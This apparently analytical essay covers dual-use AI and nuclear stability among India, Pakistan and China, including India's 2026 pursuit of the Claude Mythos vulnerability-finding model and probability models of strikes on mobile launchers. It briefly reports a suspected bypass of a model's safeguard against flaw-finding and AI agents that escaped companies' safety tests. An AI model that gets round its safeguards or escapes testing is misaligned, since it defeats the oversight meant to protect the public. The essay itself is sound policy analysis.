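A vulnerability-finding model is an AI model that searches software for flaws an intruder could use. All three questions remain open for such a model, because a bank, an air force and a nuclear command network may run some of the same code. The missile is clearly military, but it may be the most dangerous tool in the table, since the other side might have to react before learning which warhead it carries.

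An official's assurance can be honest but fail to address the listener's concern. If India said that a new image classifier belonged to its civil space agency, a Pakistani planner would still not know whether the army could borrow it. An assurance that the classifier was purely for defence would still leave the planner wondering whether it could find Pakistan's missile launchers.

### Telling defence from attack

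Distinguishability is how easily an outsider can tell one use of a technology from another. Jervis (1978), in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*, argued that the dilemma almost disappears if the weapons that protect a state differ from those it would need to attack. Peaceful states could then recognise one another by what they bought. They would also get some warning when a neighbour started buying offensive weapons, and they could agree to ban them.

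Diplomats at the disarmament talks between the world wars spent a lot of time trying to draw a line between offensive and defensive weapons. The Spanish statesman Salvador de Madariaga thought there was none, because a weapon was offensive or defensive "according to which end of it you are looking at". Britain's foreign secretary, Sir John Simon, replied that some weapons were plainly on one side or the other, even if nobody could draw a fine line. Jervis mostly agrees with Simon. Forts cannot be used to invade, and most delegates accepted that heavy tanks and mobile heavy guns were especially useful to an attacker.

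Even plainly defensive equipment can help an attacker. Anti-aircraft weapons can only engage aircraft that come to them, but Egypt could not have attacked Israel in 1973 without air defences covering the battlefield. Strong defences on one border can also free an army to act on another. According to Churchill, Germany's foreign minister predicted in 1936 that central European countries would rethink their foreign policies once German fortifications kept France out. A country that makes its computer networks hard to attack might likewise feel freer to attack other people's.

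Jervis describes two clues that governments have used to spot an aggressor, and neither works well for software. The first is an interest in something with no commercial value. In 1906 Britain dismissed a Russian protest about British activity in part of Persia by arguing that the area mattered to Russia only for attacking India's frontier, or for making Britain fear such an attack. The second is having more weapons than defence requires. In January 1939 Mussolini told Neville Chamberlain that Germany was arming for defence, and Chamberlain asked why it needed more weapons when nobody could successfully attack it any longer. But data centres and language models nearly always have commercial value, and since copying a program costs almost nothing, the number of copies is weak evidence of its owner's plans.

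His observation that weapons that depend on surprise are almost always offensive fits software better. If only India knows about a flaw in a common operating system, Indian hackers can use it against Pakistan. Once India reports the flaw and the manufacturer issues a fix, hackers can use it only against people who have not installed the fix. Keeping flaws secret is therefore a sign of offensive plans and reporting them is a sign of defensive ones, but outsiders can count only the flaws that somebody has reported.

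How much this matters depends on whether attackers or defenders have the advantage. In the worst of the four combinations Jervis describes, attack is easier than defence and the two look alike. Peaceful states then buy the same weapons as aggressors, and everybody has a reason to strike first. He thought Europe before 1914 came close to this. If the two look alike but defence is easier, which he thought true of most of history, states can safely react slowly. It is not yet clear which case fits AI models that find software vulnerabilities. They help defenders to fix software and attackers to break into it, and the balance probably depends on how quickly organisations install the fixes.

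### Detection and disclosure

In *Dual Use Deception* (2023), Vaynman and Volpe adapted Jervis's idea to the line between civil and military uses and asked when states can agree to limit a dual-use technology. Each side needs enough information to catch the other cheating, but neither wants inspectors to discover its other secrets.

Distinguishability determines how much information the two sides need. It has four parts:

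- Physical characteristics: a battleship has heavy guns and armour that a cargo ship lacks.
- Development: some weapons need their own factories and methods, while others come off the same production line as civil goods.
- Deployment: an army may keep its equipment in places where no civil user would.
- Conversion speed: the longer it takes to turn a civil tool into a weapon, the more time others have to notice.

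The second variable, integration, is how widely armed forces and the civil economy use the technology. It determines how much an inspector would learn by accident. Someone who visits a drone factory to check that it makes no armed drones will also see how it makes unarmed ones, and might work out which buildings to bomb in a war.

| | Few uses (low integration) | Many uses (high integration) |
|---|---|---|
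| **Easy to tell apart** | Few obstacles. Long-range rockets since 1970: agreements with various kinds of checking | Inspectors might see too much. Warships and aircraft: agreements that states check from outside or with limited inspections |
| **Hard to tell apart** | Cheating is hard to spot. Nuclear technology: an agreement with intrusive inspections | A "dead zone" with both problems. Cyber weapons, drones since 2006 and space technology since 1970: no agreements |

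In 1964 the United States and the Soviet Union discussed a freeze on ballistic missiles. Soviet space rockets and nuclear missiles used the same boosters and launch sites, so the Americans wanted to inspect both, and the talks failed when the Soviets refused. By the early 1970s the two were easier to tell apart because the missiles were in hardened silos, while space rockets had become larger and took off from well-known sites. The Americans stopped asking for inspections, and the two sides agreed on limits. Better spy satellites may also have helped, but Vaynman and Volpe point to a 1971 American intelligence estimate that emphasised the differences between the rockets themselves.

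Civil and military space technology became harder to tell apart. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967, which banned nuclear weapons in orbit, needed no inspections because American officials were confident they could recognise an orbiting bomb. But during the 1970s the United States and the Soviet Union developed spacecraft that could dock with a satellite to repair or wreck it. Soviet negotiators wanted to ban the American Space Shuttle as an anti-satellite weapon, and the Americans struggled to find a way to prove it was not one. Three rounds of talks on anti-satellite weapons failed between 1978 and 1989. The Reagan administration told Congress in 1984 that nobody could verify a full ban and that inspections might reveal too much.

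Civil and military nuclear programmes are also hard to tell apart, because the same plants can make fuel for both. States still accepted inspections, and Vaynman and Volpe think this was because a visitor to a reactor learns little about a country's tanks or aircraft. In 1967 West German officials worried that the Soviets would use the inspectors to steal industrial secrets, but said nothing about wider military secrets.

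The full study covers 24 technologies in 29 episodes, since some technologies changed category over time. By the researchers' scoring, 23 episodes strongly support the theory, one supports it moderately and five are neutral. These scores are limited as evidence because the same two people defined the variables, scored the technologies and judged the fit. They count motor vehicles as strong support, although their summary lists no failed attempt to limit them, and perhaps nobody wanted to. The Biological Weapons Convention is a treaty in the dead zone, yet they count it as moderate support because it has no system of verification. Scoring it this way makes the theory rather hard to refute.

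The superpowers agreed on missile limits in SALT II, but in the same period they could not agree on anti-satellite weapons. Their general relations were the same in both negotiations, so something else must explain the different outcomes, and the technology is a good candidate.

The theory is about treaties, but it also helps explain why statements about dual-use tools are so hard to believe. If a tool's military and civil uses are hard to tell apart, the listener cannot check the minister's account from outside. If the tool is also highly integrated, the minister cannot safely prove his account by allowing an inspection. In the dead zone, where both conditions hold, even an honest and willing minister may be unable to show that his statement is true.

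### Where AI belongs

Vaynman and Volpe expect AI to fall into the dead zone. They argue that military AI will probably look like civil AI from outside, and that any sign of its purpose will be hidden in the source code. States will not show each other that code, because it would reveal methods that are likely to appear in many other weapons and products.

This is a forecast, since AI is not one of the 24 technologies in the study. The study also excludes anything that only improves other weapons or does support work, which describes most military AI now in use. The technologies in the study most similar to AI are cyber weapons and recent drones. States have considered limits on both but agreed on none, so the forecast is reasonable, though it rests on analogy.

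"Artificial intelligence" may also be too broad a category to classify as civil or military. States have reached agreements on other troublesome technologies by singling out a narrow use. The Geneva Protocol of 1925 restricted only the use of chemical and biological weapons in war, which was the most visible thing a state could do with them, and did not try to sort harmless laboratories from dangerous ones. The 1968 Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty barred states without nuclear weapons from acquiring them but let those states make nuclear fuel under inspection.

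Some uses of AI are easier to separate than others:

- **Armed drones that choose their own targets.** A large drone with a warhead is plainly military, and Vaynman and Volpe rate the drones of 1982 to 2006 as easy to distinguish from civil aircraft. What an outsider cannot see is whether a person approves each target, and a software update could change that overnight.
- **Image classifiers.** A program that recognises missile launchers has usually learned from labelled pictures of launchers, which a program for measuring crops does not need. The difference is real, but an outsider would need access to the training data to see it.
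- **Software that could launch nuclear weapons by itself.** No civilian needs this, and it would exist in only one part of the armed forces, so integration is low. By the theory, states should be able to accept inspections, as they did for reactors. But a nuclear command network is among a state's most closely guarded secrets, and no government is likely to show it to a rival. Integration measures how many other things an inspector might learn about, but not how sensitive the thing under inspection is.
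- **Vulnerability-finding models.** Separating this use from the rest of AI helps very little, because the search for flaws is the same whatever the user does with them afterwards.

The case for looking at particular uses is good for telling civil from military purposes, weaker for telling defence from attack, and weaker still for judging how much control humans have. Vaynman and Volpe suggest that for technologies in the dead zone, states should try to regulate behaviour rather than possession. Other states can see the effects of an action without inspecting the tool, but only after the damage has been done.

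### India's pursuit of Mythos

In 2026 India spent months seeking access to Claude Mythos Preview, an AI model that belongs to the hardest of these groups. The model, which the American company Anthropic announced in April, found previously unknown flaws in major operating systems. Anthropic gave access only to selected organisations, through a scheme called Project Glasswing whose members include Apple, Google and Microsoft. A policy brief by the Takshashila Institution (2026), an Indian think tank, cites a British government test in which Mythos completed 73 per cent of expert-level hacking exercises. Before April 2025, no model could complete any of them.

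Indian officials openly acknowledged that such models could attack as well as defend. On 26 April the Indian Computer Emergency Response Team (CERT-In), the national agency that responds to attacks on computer networks, issued a warning about models such as Mythos. It said they could find flaws, write code to exploit them and carry out attacks in several stages without human help (Zee Business, *CERT-In flags ‘high-severity’ AI cyber risks amid Claude Mythos concerns*, 2026). *The Making of a Mythos* (Pradhan, 2026), a brief published a month later by a defence research institute in Delhi, treated the model mainly as a problem of unequal access and urged India to replace or update its ageing systems.

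In June 2026, the Free Press Journal's *Few Indian Entities Get Access To Anthropic's Mythos AI Model* reported that a small number of Indian organisations, which it did not name, would be able to use Mythos Preview through Glasswing.

On 12 June the US commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, ordered Anthropic to stop exporting Mythos and its publicly available relative, Fable, anywhere in the world or to any foreign national. Pakistan Today's *US blocks Anthropic AI exports over security fears* (2026), drawing on Reuters, says that officials had concluded that military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern could use the models. Anthropic took both offline for everybody that day. It said the government believed there was a way to bypass the safeguard meant to stop people using Fable to find software flaws. The company argued that the bypass had exposed only minor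 flaws, which other public models could also find. Lawyers raised a separate doubt, because companies usually provide AI models remotely and export rules do not normally cover that.

On 3 July S. Krishnan, the senior civil servant in India's IT ministry, said that India was still talking to American officials about joining Glasswing so that it could "stress-test" its systems. Ten days later he said that Mythos had found flaws that nobody had noticed or that had seemed too unimportant or expensive to fix, and that India wanted to find and correct such flaws systematically. He acknowledged that American export restrictions remained an obstacle. Meanwhile, CERT-In had set up a "war room" where it tested code with other AI models to prepare for using Mythos.

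News reports differ on how good those substitutes were. IANS's *India in talks with US to access Anthropic's AI model* (2026) says that existing models could do 60 to 70 per cent of the testing, while IANS's *India Seeks Anthropic's Mythos AI for Cybersecurity Boost* (2026) says that they had 60 to 70 per cent of Mythos's capabilities. If the tests the substitutes can do are the easiest ones, they may be of little use for the rest, which could cover the flaws that matter most to an attacker. A Pakistani analyst who had read only the second report might think that India already had most of what it wanted.

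On 3 November, unnamed sources in the IT ministry said that CERT-In had gained access to Mythos. According to Free Press Journal's *India's Cybersecurity Agency CERT-In Gets Access To Anthropic's Claude Mythos* (2026), they said the agency would start slowly because "the cure should not be worse than the problem". The newspaper's summary adds that CERT-In is using limited data in an isolated environment, but the article beneath it, from the news agency PTI, does not mention either detail.

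### What Pakistan could check

| Question | Could a Pakistani analyst check? |
|---|---|
| Is CERT-In a civil agency? | Yes, from Indian official documents |
| Did the United States restrict exports? | Yes, Reuters saw the letter |
| What warnings and contracts does CERT-In publish? | Yes, they are on its website |
| Does CERT-In have Mythos? | Partly, as the sources are unnamed |
| Which Indian organisations were due to get access in June? | No |
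| Which substitute models does CERT-In use, and how good are they? | No |
| What software does it test, and does it report every flaw? | No |
| Do the armed forces or intelligence services see the results? | No |

The facts an outsider can check are mostly reassuring. CERT-In comes under the IT ministry, and the government's Press Information Bureau paper *CERT-In* (2026) calls it India's "frontline defender" against cyber threats. The agency's website, CERT-In's *Advisories*, has public warnings, notes on software flaws, legal directions and tenders. India also has a real problem to solve. Hindustan Times' *The two kinds of AI attacker CERT-In flagged* (2026) describes an October warning about AI agents, some run by criminals and others that had strayed out of AI companies' safety tests. Goswamy's *What AI Agent Attacks Mean for India's Cyberspace* (2026) describes the first incident India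 has publicly reported in which an AI agent, rather than a human hacker, was responsible.

Krishnan had said that neglected flaws were part of the reason for wanting Mythos. That is largely consistent with the October warning, in which the attackers had exploited old and well-known weaknesses, though a sceptic might object that India hardly needed the world's most restricted tool for finding flaws to deal with those.

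Outsiders cannot check the facts that would settle whether India is using Mythos for defence or attack. If CERT-In found 100 new flaws and reported 90 of them, an analyst in Islamabad would see 90 reports, just as if it had found only 90. India could fix the other ten flaws on its own government's computers and keep them secret for use against somebody else's. India also has no clear public doctrine that would help outsiders judge its intentions. A paper from the Carnegie Endowment (2025) found "considerable ambiguity" about India's approach to cyber operations.

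If software companies credited CERT-In with finding more new flaws, that would be indirect evidence that the agency was reporting what it found, and Pakistan could then repair the same flaws in its own systems. If Mythos runs on Anthropic's computers, the American company may be able to see what India asks it to examine, which makes Mythos an awkward tool for planning a secret attack. The substitutes could be more worrying if India can download any of them and run them on its own machines, where no outsider would see how it used them.

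The American restriction is harder to interpret. It gave Pakistan evidence from a well-informed government that these models could help military intelligence. But Washington was worried about harm to the United States, so even if it approved India's access, Pakistan could infer little about the danger to itself. The request itself is also weak evidence, because nearly any government that wanted to protect its own networks or break into someone else's would want Mythos.

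No Pakistani official or analyst seems to have commented publicly on CERT-In's access to Mythos, although comments in Urdu or in private may have gone unnoticed abroad. The nearest published commentary is about Indian AI or cyber threats in general. Tareen's *The New Battlefield* (2026), an article in the online journal Stratheia, discusses AI as part of what its title calls "India's Proxy War" and the security challenges it creates for Pakistan. Khan's *Cyber Warfare* (July 2026) argues that cybersecurity should become central to Pakistan's national defence. Pakistan Today's account of the American order does not mention India.

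Three days after the news about CERT-In, The Express Tribune's *AI tools increase cyberattack risks* (2026) reported that Pakistan's national emergency response team had warned of AI-assisted attacks on critical infrastructure. The timing is poor evidence that this was a reply to India, since CERT-In had been giving Indians much the same warning since April. If Pakistan's team asked for Mythos, it could give the same reasons as CERT-In, and an analyst in Delhi would have just as much trouble checking them.

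## Why a remark about AI can raise fears for a nuclear arsenal

A Pakistani planner cannot check what India does with a program that sorts satellite images, and one possible use matters more than the rest. The program might help India find the heavy lorries that carry, raise and fire Pakistan's nuclear missiles. If India could destroy these mobile launchers before they fired, Pakistan would lose much of its second-strike capability. The minister who promises to use AI "to meet every threat" does not mention launchers, but a worried listener can get from his words to a nuclear attack in a few steps:

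1. The rival is adopting AI.
2. AI improves the rival's surveillance.
3. Better surveillance finds mobile launchers.
4. The rival can destroy the launchers it finds before they move or fire.
5. The rival might therefore strike first.
6. So the arsenal must be scattered more widely, enlarged or made ready for earlier use.

AI can raise fears for a nuclear arsenal even if it is not part of anyone's nuclear forces. The analyst Sahar Khan (2026) argues in *AI Is Quietly Reshaping Nuclear Risk in South Asia* that it only has to change what leaders believe about whether their weapons would survive. Experts from South Asia and elsewhere had already agreed, in essays collected by Topychkanov (2020) in *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on Strategic Stability and Nuclear Risk*, that AI could cast doubt on second-strike capabilities. They did not expect it to cause a nuclear war in the foreseeable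 future, partly because India and Pakistan then had few military uses for it.

If the planner gives each of the first five steps a 70 per cent chance of being true, assuming the ones before it are, the chance that all five are true is only about 17 per cent. But the planner in the earlier example found it worth preparing for anything above 10 per cent, and losing a nuclear arsenal would be far worse than the loss in that example, so a government can still act on a chain of reasoning that is probably wrong.

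### AI in the nuclear forces

The first step is almost certainly true, but an army can adopt AI without using it to look for missiles. Saalman's February 2026 SIPRI survey, *AI in Chinese, Indian and US Nuclear Postures, Norms and Systems*, examined what is publicly known about AI in those countries' nuclear forces, but did not cover Pakistan. Indian officials disclosed the least. A 2022 government report on AI in defence never uses the word "nuclear", and Indian envoys to the United Nations refused to talk to Saalman about the connection between AI and nuclear weapons.

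The details about Indian weapons come mostly from news reports, trade magazines and companies. In February 2025 the director of a state missile laboratory said it was using AI to streamline production, including of the nuclear-capable Agni and Prithvi missiles. India's Rafale fighters, which can also carry nuclear weapons, reportedly have a French processor that handles images up to 100 times faster than earlier models. Some of the other details are guesses. For example, Saalman suggests that India's Mirage 2000 aircraft may have some AI because France has upgraded its own with it.

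The survey often uses words such as "may", "likely" and "potential", and according to several entries, nobody outside knows exactly what the AI does. None of the entries shows that AI picks India's nuclear targets or would help to launch a missile. The claim about production is among the firmer ones, because it comes from an official in a position to know. A Pakistani planner might not find it reassuring, since a missile with fewer faults is more likely to work.

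### Looking for a lorry

Surveillance has improved, with or without AI. *India's Counterforce Temptations* (Clary and Narang, 2019) compares what India could see in 2003 and in 2018. In 2003 India's best satellites could make out objects no smaller than about six metres across, which was good enough for spotting aircraft hangars but almost useless for vehicles. By 2018 at least six satellites could show details of a metre or less. India had also bought Israeli drones with a range of 1,000 kilometres, and a private company was photographing the same places every day with 150 small satellites.

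AI hardly figures in that comparison, which is about cameras, radars and missiles. It would probably help by examining more images than human analysts could. According to Saalman, a Chinese satellite with AI on board tracked an American aircraft carrier in May 2022. But a carrier is more than 300 metres long and has no cover to hide under at sea.

A program can only work with the pictures it gets. Ordinary satellite cameras capture very little at night or through thick cloud. Radar works in both, but India had only two radar satellites in 2018. Clary and Narang say that a radar image with one-metre detail could show whether a launcher was at a known site, which is much easier than finding one that has left. The program also needs example pictures to learn from, and India probably has few of Pakistani launchers hidden as they would be in a war.

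Even a good program would raise many false alarms. Suppose 50 launchers are on the road among 50,000 other heavy lorries. The program recognises 95 per cent of the launchers and mistakes only 1 per cent of the lorries for launchers. It would flag about 48 launchers and 500 lorries, so fewer than one in eleven flagged vehicles would be a launcher.

Pakistan could make its mobile missile launchers harder to find by building decoys. A study by the RAND Corporation, an American research organisation, described a missile launcher as "little more than a dressed-up tractor-trailer rig", so copies are cheap to build. In the 1991 Gulf War, American and allied aircraft carried out nearly 1,500 strikes against Iraq's mobile Scud launchers. The crews believed they had destroyed about eighty launchers, but they probably destroyed none, and many of their targets seem to have been decoys or fuel tankers.

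India would have some advantages that the Americans lacked in 1991. It has probably been studying Pakistan's launch sites and hiding places for decades, whereas the Americans had not identified Iraq's before the air campaign began. A drone could also circle over a known missile base and follow every large vehicle that left, so India would not have to search the whole country. Pakistan could shoot the drone down, but air defences placed near a secret site would help reveal it.

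India would then have to hit the launcher before it moved. A launcher driving at 30 kilometres an hour could be anywhere within three kilometres of where it started after six minutes, about the time a missile takes to fly from Delhi to Islamabad. Clary and Narang think India would probably have to use nuclear weapons, partly because a bigger blast makes up for not knowing exactly where the target is.

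### Fifty launchers

Suppose Pakistan has 50 launchers and India has an 80 per cent chance of destroying each one, with each strike succeeding or failing independently of the others. On average, ten launchers survive. If AI raises the chance to 95 per cent, the average falls to 2.5, but the chance that India destroys all 50 is still only about 8 per cent (0.95^50). In the other 92 per cent of cases, at least one launcher survives, and one missile could destroy much of a city.

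India would need about a 98.6 per cent chance of destroying each launcher to have an even chance of destroying them all. It would have to find, follow and hit every one, so small weaknesses at each step compound. If India has a 95 per cent chance of knowing where a launcher is and a 95 per cent chance of destroying it once it knows, its chance against each launcher is about 90 per cent, and its chance of destroying them all falls below 1 per cent.

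These results depend heavily on the assumption that each launcher's survival is independent of the others'. Suppose the 50 launchers are still in ten garrisons of five, and a strike on a garrison destroys either all five or none. If each strike has a 95 per cent chance of success, the average number of surviving launchers is still 2.5. But India now needs ten successes instead of 50, so the chance that no launcher survives rises to 60 per cent.

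Weather can have a similar effect. Suppose India destroys each launcher with a probability of 0.99 on clear days, which make up four-fifths of the year, and 0.79 on cloudy ones. The average probability for each launcher is again 0.95, but the chance of destroying every launcher on a random day is 48 per cent. An attacker who could wait for a clear day would have a 60 per cent chance.

| How the strikes work | Average number of survivors | Chance that none survives |
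|---|---|---|
| 0.80 against each launcher, independent | 10 | About 1 in 70,000 |
| 0.95 against each launcher, independent | 2.5 | 8% |
| 0.95 on average, depending on the weather | 2.5 | 48% |
| 0.95 against each of ten garrisons | 2.5 | 60% |

AI could make launchers more likely to survive together or to be found together, because the same program would examine every picture. If a new kind of camouflage net fooled the program once, it would probably fool it everywhere, and many launchers would survive. If Indian hackers broke into the network Pakistan uses to send orders to its launchers, they might find all of them at once. Pakistan cannot be sure which case it is in, so it cannot take much comfort from the 8 per cent.

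A second warhead for each target helps only against some kinds of failure. If each warhead has an independent 80 per cent chance of hitting, two give a 96 per cent chance of at least one hit. But if the first missed because the launcher had moved, a second aimed at the same place would miss too.

Missile defences could make an imperfect strike more tempting. Clary and Narang imagine India destroying 90 per cent of Pakistan's long-range missiles and shooting down the five or so that were left, though they say India's defences could not do this at the time. In the example with 50 launchers, if each surviving launcher fired one missile and India stopped 80 per cent of them, the chance that nothing got through would rise from 8 to about 60 per cent.

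Rajagopalan's *India and Counterforce* (2020) is the most detailed Indian reply to Clary and Narang. He objects that such defences would cover only Delhi and perhaps one or two other places. India has nine cities with more than five million people, so Pakistan could aim at the unprotected ones. Pakistan could also use aircraft and cruise missiles, and even the short-range Nasr can reach Amritsar and Jammu.

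Rajagopalan also doubts that India has enough weapons. Using estimates from 2018, he counted up to 77 Pakistani missile targets and assumed that India would need at least two missiles for each. His argument that India had fewer warheads than Pakistan is out of date, since India's stockpile of about 190 is now larger. But firing two at each of the 77 targets would use 154 warheads and leave about 36 to deter China. Clary and Narang calculate that India might need nearly 100 more to destroy Pakistan's nuclear-capable aircraft once they had scattered to other runways.

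### Whether India would strike first

A leader who expects peace would need near-certain success before attacking, and India is far from that. In a crisis, however, the leader may compare an imperfect strike with suffering a full attack. If Pakistan fired all 50 missiles, India would face 50 if it waited, but an average of 2.5 if it had struck first and the strike was 95 per cent effective. By missile count alone, striking first looks better once the chance of a Pakistani attack exceeds 5 per cent. If the strike were 80 per cent effective, the threshold would be 20 per cent.

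This count is crude, because the first few missiles to land on cities would do a disproportionate share of the harm, and the Indian strike would itself kill enormous numbers of people. But it shows why better surveillance could be dangerous even if it never made a disarming strike reliable. Pakistan would know that India's threshold for striking had fallen, so it would have a reason to fire early, and that would give India a reason to fire even earlier.

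Clary and Narang think some Indian officials have been drawn into this logic. After Pakistan answered Cold Start with the Nasr, India's official threat was massive retaliation for any nuclear attack, even one on its troops in Pakistan. Few people believed that India would destroy Pakistani cities over a battlefield weapon. Limited retaliation would leave Pakistan free to strike Indian cities with its longer-range missiles. The third option was to destroy those missiles, perhaps several dozen in all. If Pakistan expected such an attack, it would fire them first, so India would have to be willing to strike before Pakistan did, which conflicts with India's promise of no first use.

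They point to hardware, including more accurate missiles, better surveillance and missile defences. They also cite a series of remarks, mostly from former officials, but Rajagopalan disputes nearly all of these remarks.

| Remark | How Clary and Narang read it | Rajagopalan's reply |
|---|---|---|
| Prime Minister Vajpayee, 2000: Pakistan is mistaken if it thinks India would wait for a bomb to fall | An early hint of striking first | Only one newspaper reported these words, and the official summary has him repeating the pledge |
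| Shivshankar Menon, national security adviser, 2010: "no first use against non-nuclear weapons states" | The pledge might not cover Pakistan or China | Probably a typing error that dropped the words "and non-use"; the ministry later corrected it |
| Menon's memoir, 2016: there is a "potential gray area" if an enemy launch is certain and imminent | The doctrine may already allow India to go first | The same book defends no first use, and so did Menon in interviews |
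| Defence Minister Manohar Parrikar, 2016: "why should I bind myself?" | A serving minister weakened the pledge without a formal rebuke | He said it was his own opinion, and two ministries confirmed that the policy had not changed |
| General B. S. Nagal, former head of India's nuclear forces, 2014 to 2019: India should drop the pledge | Senior people want the option of a disarming strike | Nobody needs to recommend a change that has already happened |

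Rajagopalan's argument about the 2010 speech is the more convincing one. The sentence made little sense as it stood, because any nuclear attack on a country without nuclear weapons would be a first use. Yet a well-informed analyst in Delhi had insisted that the wording was deliberate, and a few words missing from a transcript were taken as evidence of a new nuclear strategy.

Menon's memoir is harder to explain away, because a person can support a promise and still think it has an exception. Rajagopalan points out that officials restated India's no-first-use pledge at least 20 times in a decade, but repeating it does not settle what "first" means. A draft doctrine of 1999 promised only that India would not be the first to "initiate" a nuclear strike, and in 2012 a group of retired officials argued that an enemy initiates one by fitting warheads to missiles and deploying them with intent to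 use them. On that reading, India could fire the first missile and say it had kept its word.

Rajagopalan also complains that Clary and Narang are unclear themselves. Their title uses the word "temptations", elsewhere they describe a "conscious pursuit" of options, and in other places they say only that new technology allows Indians to start thinking about a first strike. These are different claims and need different evidence. The criticism is fair, and it shows that scholars, like ministers, can be vague.

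The two sides also explain the hardware differently. Rajagopalan thinks that India's defence scientists build accurate missiles for prestige and to advance their careers, and that its drones and satellites are mainly for watching terrorists. Clary and Narang had already argued against this kind of explanation, saying that a poor country would not keep paying for such expensive systems without a strategic purpose. Rajagopalan's account fits India's history of disorganised defence planning, but it would not reassure Pakistan much, because India can also use those drones to watch missile bases.

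The dispute had spread before the article appeared. In 2017 Narang told a conference in Washington that India "will not allow Pakistan to go first", a remark that War on the Rocks quoted and called startling. South Asian Voices reported that the remark drew wide attention and that a well-known Indian columnist took it up. In another Indian reply, on a page of articles titled The Diplomat's *Counterforce*, Manpreet Sethi called the search for a new strategy "ghost hunting". In 2018 an officer in the organisation that manages Pakistan's nuclear weapons wrote that India's "incoherent nuclear expansion" would force its adversaries to respond.

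### How a frightened government might respond

Clary and Narang conclude that destroying Pakistan's arsenal would be "exceptionally difficult". They worry more about what Pakistan might do merely because it fears an attempt.

Some responses are much safer than others. If each launcher had a 95 per cent chance of being destroyed, doubling Pakistan's launchers to 100 would cut the chance of losing them all from 8 to 0.6 per cent. But India might respond to the larger arsenal by enlarging its own. Suppose Pakistan instead built 50 perfect decoys and India had 50 warheads to fire. On average, only half the warheads would be aimed at real launchers, and about 26 launchers would survive, compared with 2.5 without decoys. About 52 would survive the same attack if Pakistan had 100 real launchers, but decoys add no nuclear weapons for India to match.

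Other measures that protect the weapons bring problems of their own:

- **Scattering.** An American study found that moving bombers to the edges of their bases cut losses from one nuclear explosion from 80 to 22 per cent. But nuclear weapons that are always on the move are easier for militants to steal.
- **Several warheads on one missile.** They help to get past missile defences, and Pakistan tested such a missile in 2017. But the missile becomes a better target, since one Indian warhead could destroy four Pakistani ones.
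- **Submarines.** They are hard to find at sea, but most would be in port when a crisis began, and India would have a reason to attack them there.

Making weapons ready for earlier use is the most dangerous response, because it leaves less time to discover a mistake. India may already have moved in that direction. Former officers told Narang that India could fire some of its weapons within minutes or even seconds of an order. Clary and Narang point out that this also removes a warning sign for Pakistan, which might once have seen India bringing warheads and missiles together.

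### The missile that nobody meant to fire

On the evening of 9 March 2022, an Indian BrahMos cruise missile flew into Pakistan and crashed near the town of Mian Channu, about 124 kilometres from the border. It was unarmed and hurt nobody. According to Pakistan's military, it spent less than four minutes in Pakistani airspace.

India did not warn Pakistan that the missile was coming, and Pakistan's officers had less than four minutes to decide what it was. Pakistan's military announced the crash the next day. On 11 March, two days after the launch, India's defence ministry said that a "technical malfunction" during routine maintenance had caused an accidental firing. In August India changed its explanation and dismissed three air force officers for departing from standard procedures.

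The best clue that the launch was an accident was that it involved only one missile, when an attempt to disarm Pakistan would have needed dozens. Relations that week were also calm enough for an accident to be plausible. The type of missile would not have settled the question. An official in Russia's defence industry, which helped develop the BrahMos, had described it as able to carry a nuclear warhead, although Clary and Narang say that India's nuclear command had not officially given it that role.

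During a crisis, the same flight could have looked much more like an attack. Suppose that on a quiet day the chance of an Indian attack and the chance of an accidental launch are both 1 in 100,000, and that one attack in ten would begin with a single missile. An officer who sees a single missile should put the chance of an attack at about 9 per cent. Now suppose that a crisis raises the chance of an attack to 1 in 100 and the chance of an accident to 1 in 10,000, because crews are tired and more missiles are ready to fire. An officer who sees the same single missile should put the chance of an attack at about 91 per cent.

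AI might identify such a missile sooner and give officers more of those four minutes to think, but it could not show whether the launch was deliberate. Sahar Khan warns of automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's output, which is especially risky when signals are incomplete or an enemy is trying to deceive. A minister's boast about AI could also make a future accident harder to interpret. If India blamed the accident on its software, Pakistan would have no quick way to check whether that was true.

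### India and China

The same fears are weaker between India and China, and India has more reason to worry than China. Delhi and Beijing are about 3,800 kilometres apart. By the rough formula used for Delhi and Islamabad, a ballistic missile would take about a quarter of an hour to cover that distance, though missiles based closer to the border would take less time. The extra minutes would help officers rule out a false alarm but would not protect a launcher that China had already found.

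China could also attack India's launchers and keep most of its arsenal. Aiming two warheads at each of 50 Indian launchers would use about a sixth of China's warheads, while the same attack by India on Pakistan would use more than half of India's. An Indian strike on China's nuclear forces would be almost hopeless. Clary and Narang believe that India still plans only to retaliate against China, because China's arsenal is larger and increasingly mobile, a conventional war is unlikely, and China has its own no-first-use pledge.

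Chinese experts worry for the same reasons, but mostly about the United States. Saalman describes a 2018 report from Tsinghua University in Beijing about American work on tracking mobile launchers. It argued that AI could cause trouble just by weakening confidence in a country's ability to retaliate, even without destroying that ability. It added that better surveillance could also help, by giving more reliable information to governments that distrust each other.

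India also has to interpret China's official wording. In November 2024, President Xi Jinping and President Biden agreed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. A year later, a Chinese policy paper called for human control over "relevant weapon systems", a phrase that China had used in 2021. Saalman takes this as a sign that China's position remains unclear, but an official may just have copied familiar language.

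Weapons and satellites that India builds with China in mind can also alarm Pakistan. India's K-15 submarine missile has a range of about 750 kilometres, so from Indian waters it can reach Pakistan but no large Chinese city. Rajagopalan sees it as a stopgap until India has a missile that can reach China. India has also tested the longer-range Agni III over 1,500 kilometres, far enough to reach nearly every likely target in Pakistan. If India launched a satellite to watch Tibet, it would pass over Pakistan too, and Pakistan would have to rely on India's word about where the cameras were pointing.

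## India, Pakistan and China: what was said and how it was read since 2025

In the eighteen months after the fighting of May 2025, Indian and Pakistani officials said a lot about new military technology. Some mentioned AI, while others talked about missile shields and satellites that AI might help to run. Few of their statements were precise. The rival government answered some of them immediately and seems to have ignored others.

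### A shield that hits back

On 15 August 2025 Prime Minister Narendra Modi announced Mission Sudarshan Chakra in his Independence Day speech, naming it after the spinning disc that the Hindu god Krishna uses as a weapon. He said that by 2035 new technology would completely protect all of India's important places, including strategic sites, hospitals, railways and places of worship. The Week's *A promise to guard farmers stress on quality manufacturing* (2025) quotes him as adding that the system would "hit back at the enemy many times more".

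Modi gave a date and said what the system would protect, but not what it would consist of. Odisha Bytes, an Indian news site, remarked that he had left everyone guessing, and also quoted his promise of "targeted missile action". His remarks about the mission, as quoted in The Week, don't mention AI. That detail came from General Anil Chauhan, then Chief of Defence Staff, who called the system a "shield and sword" that would combine surveillance, AI and several kinds of sensor, Telangana Today reported.

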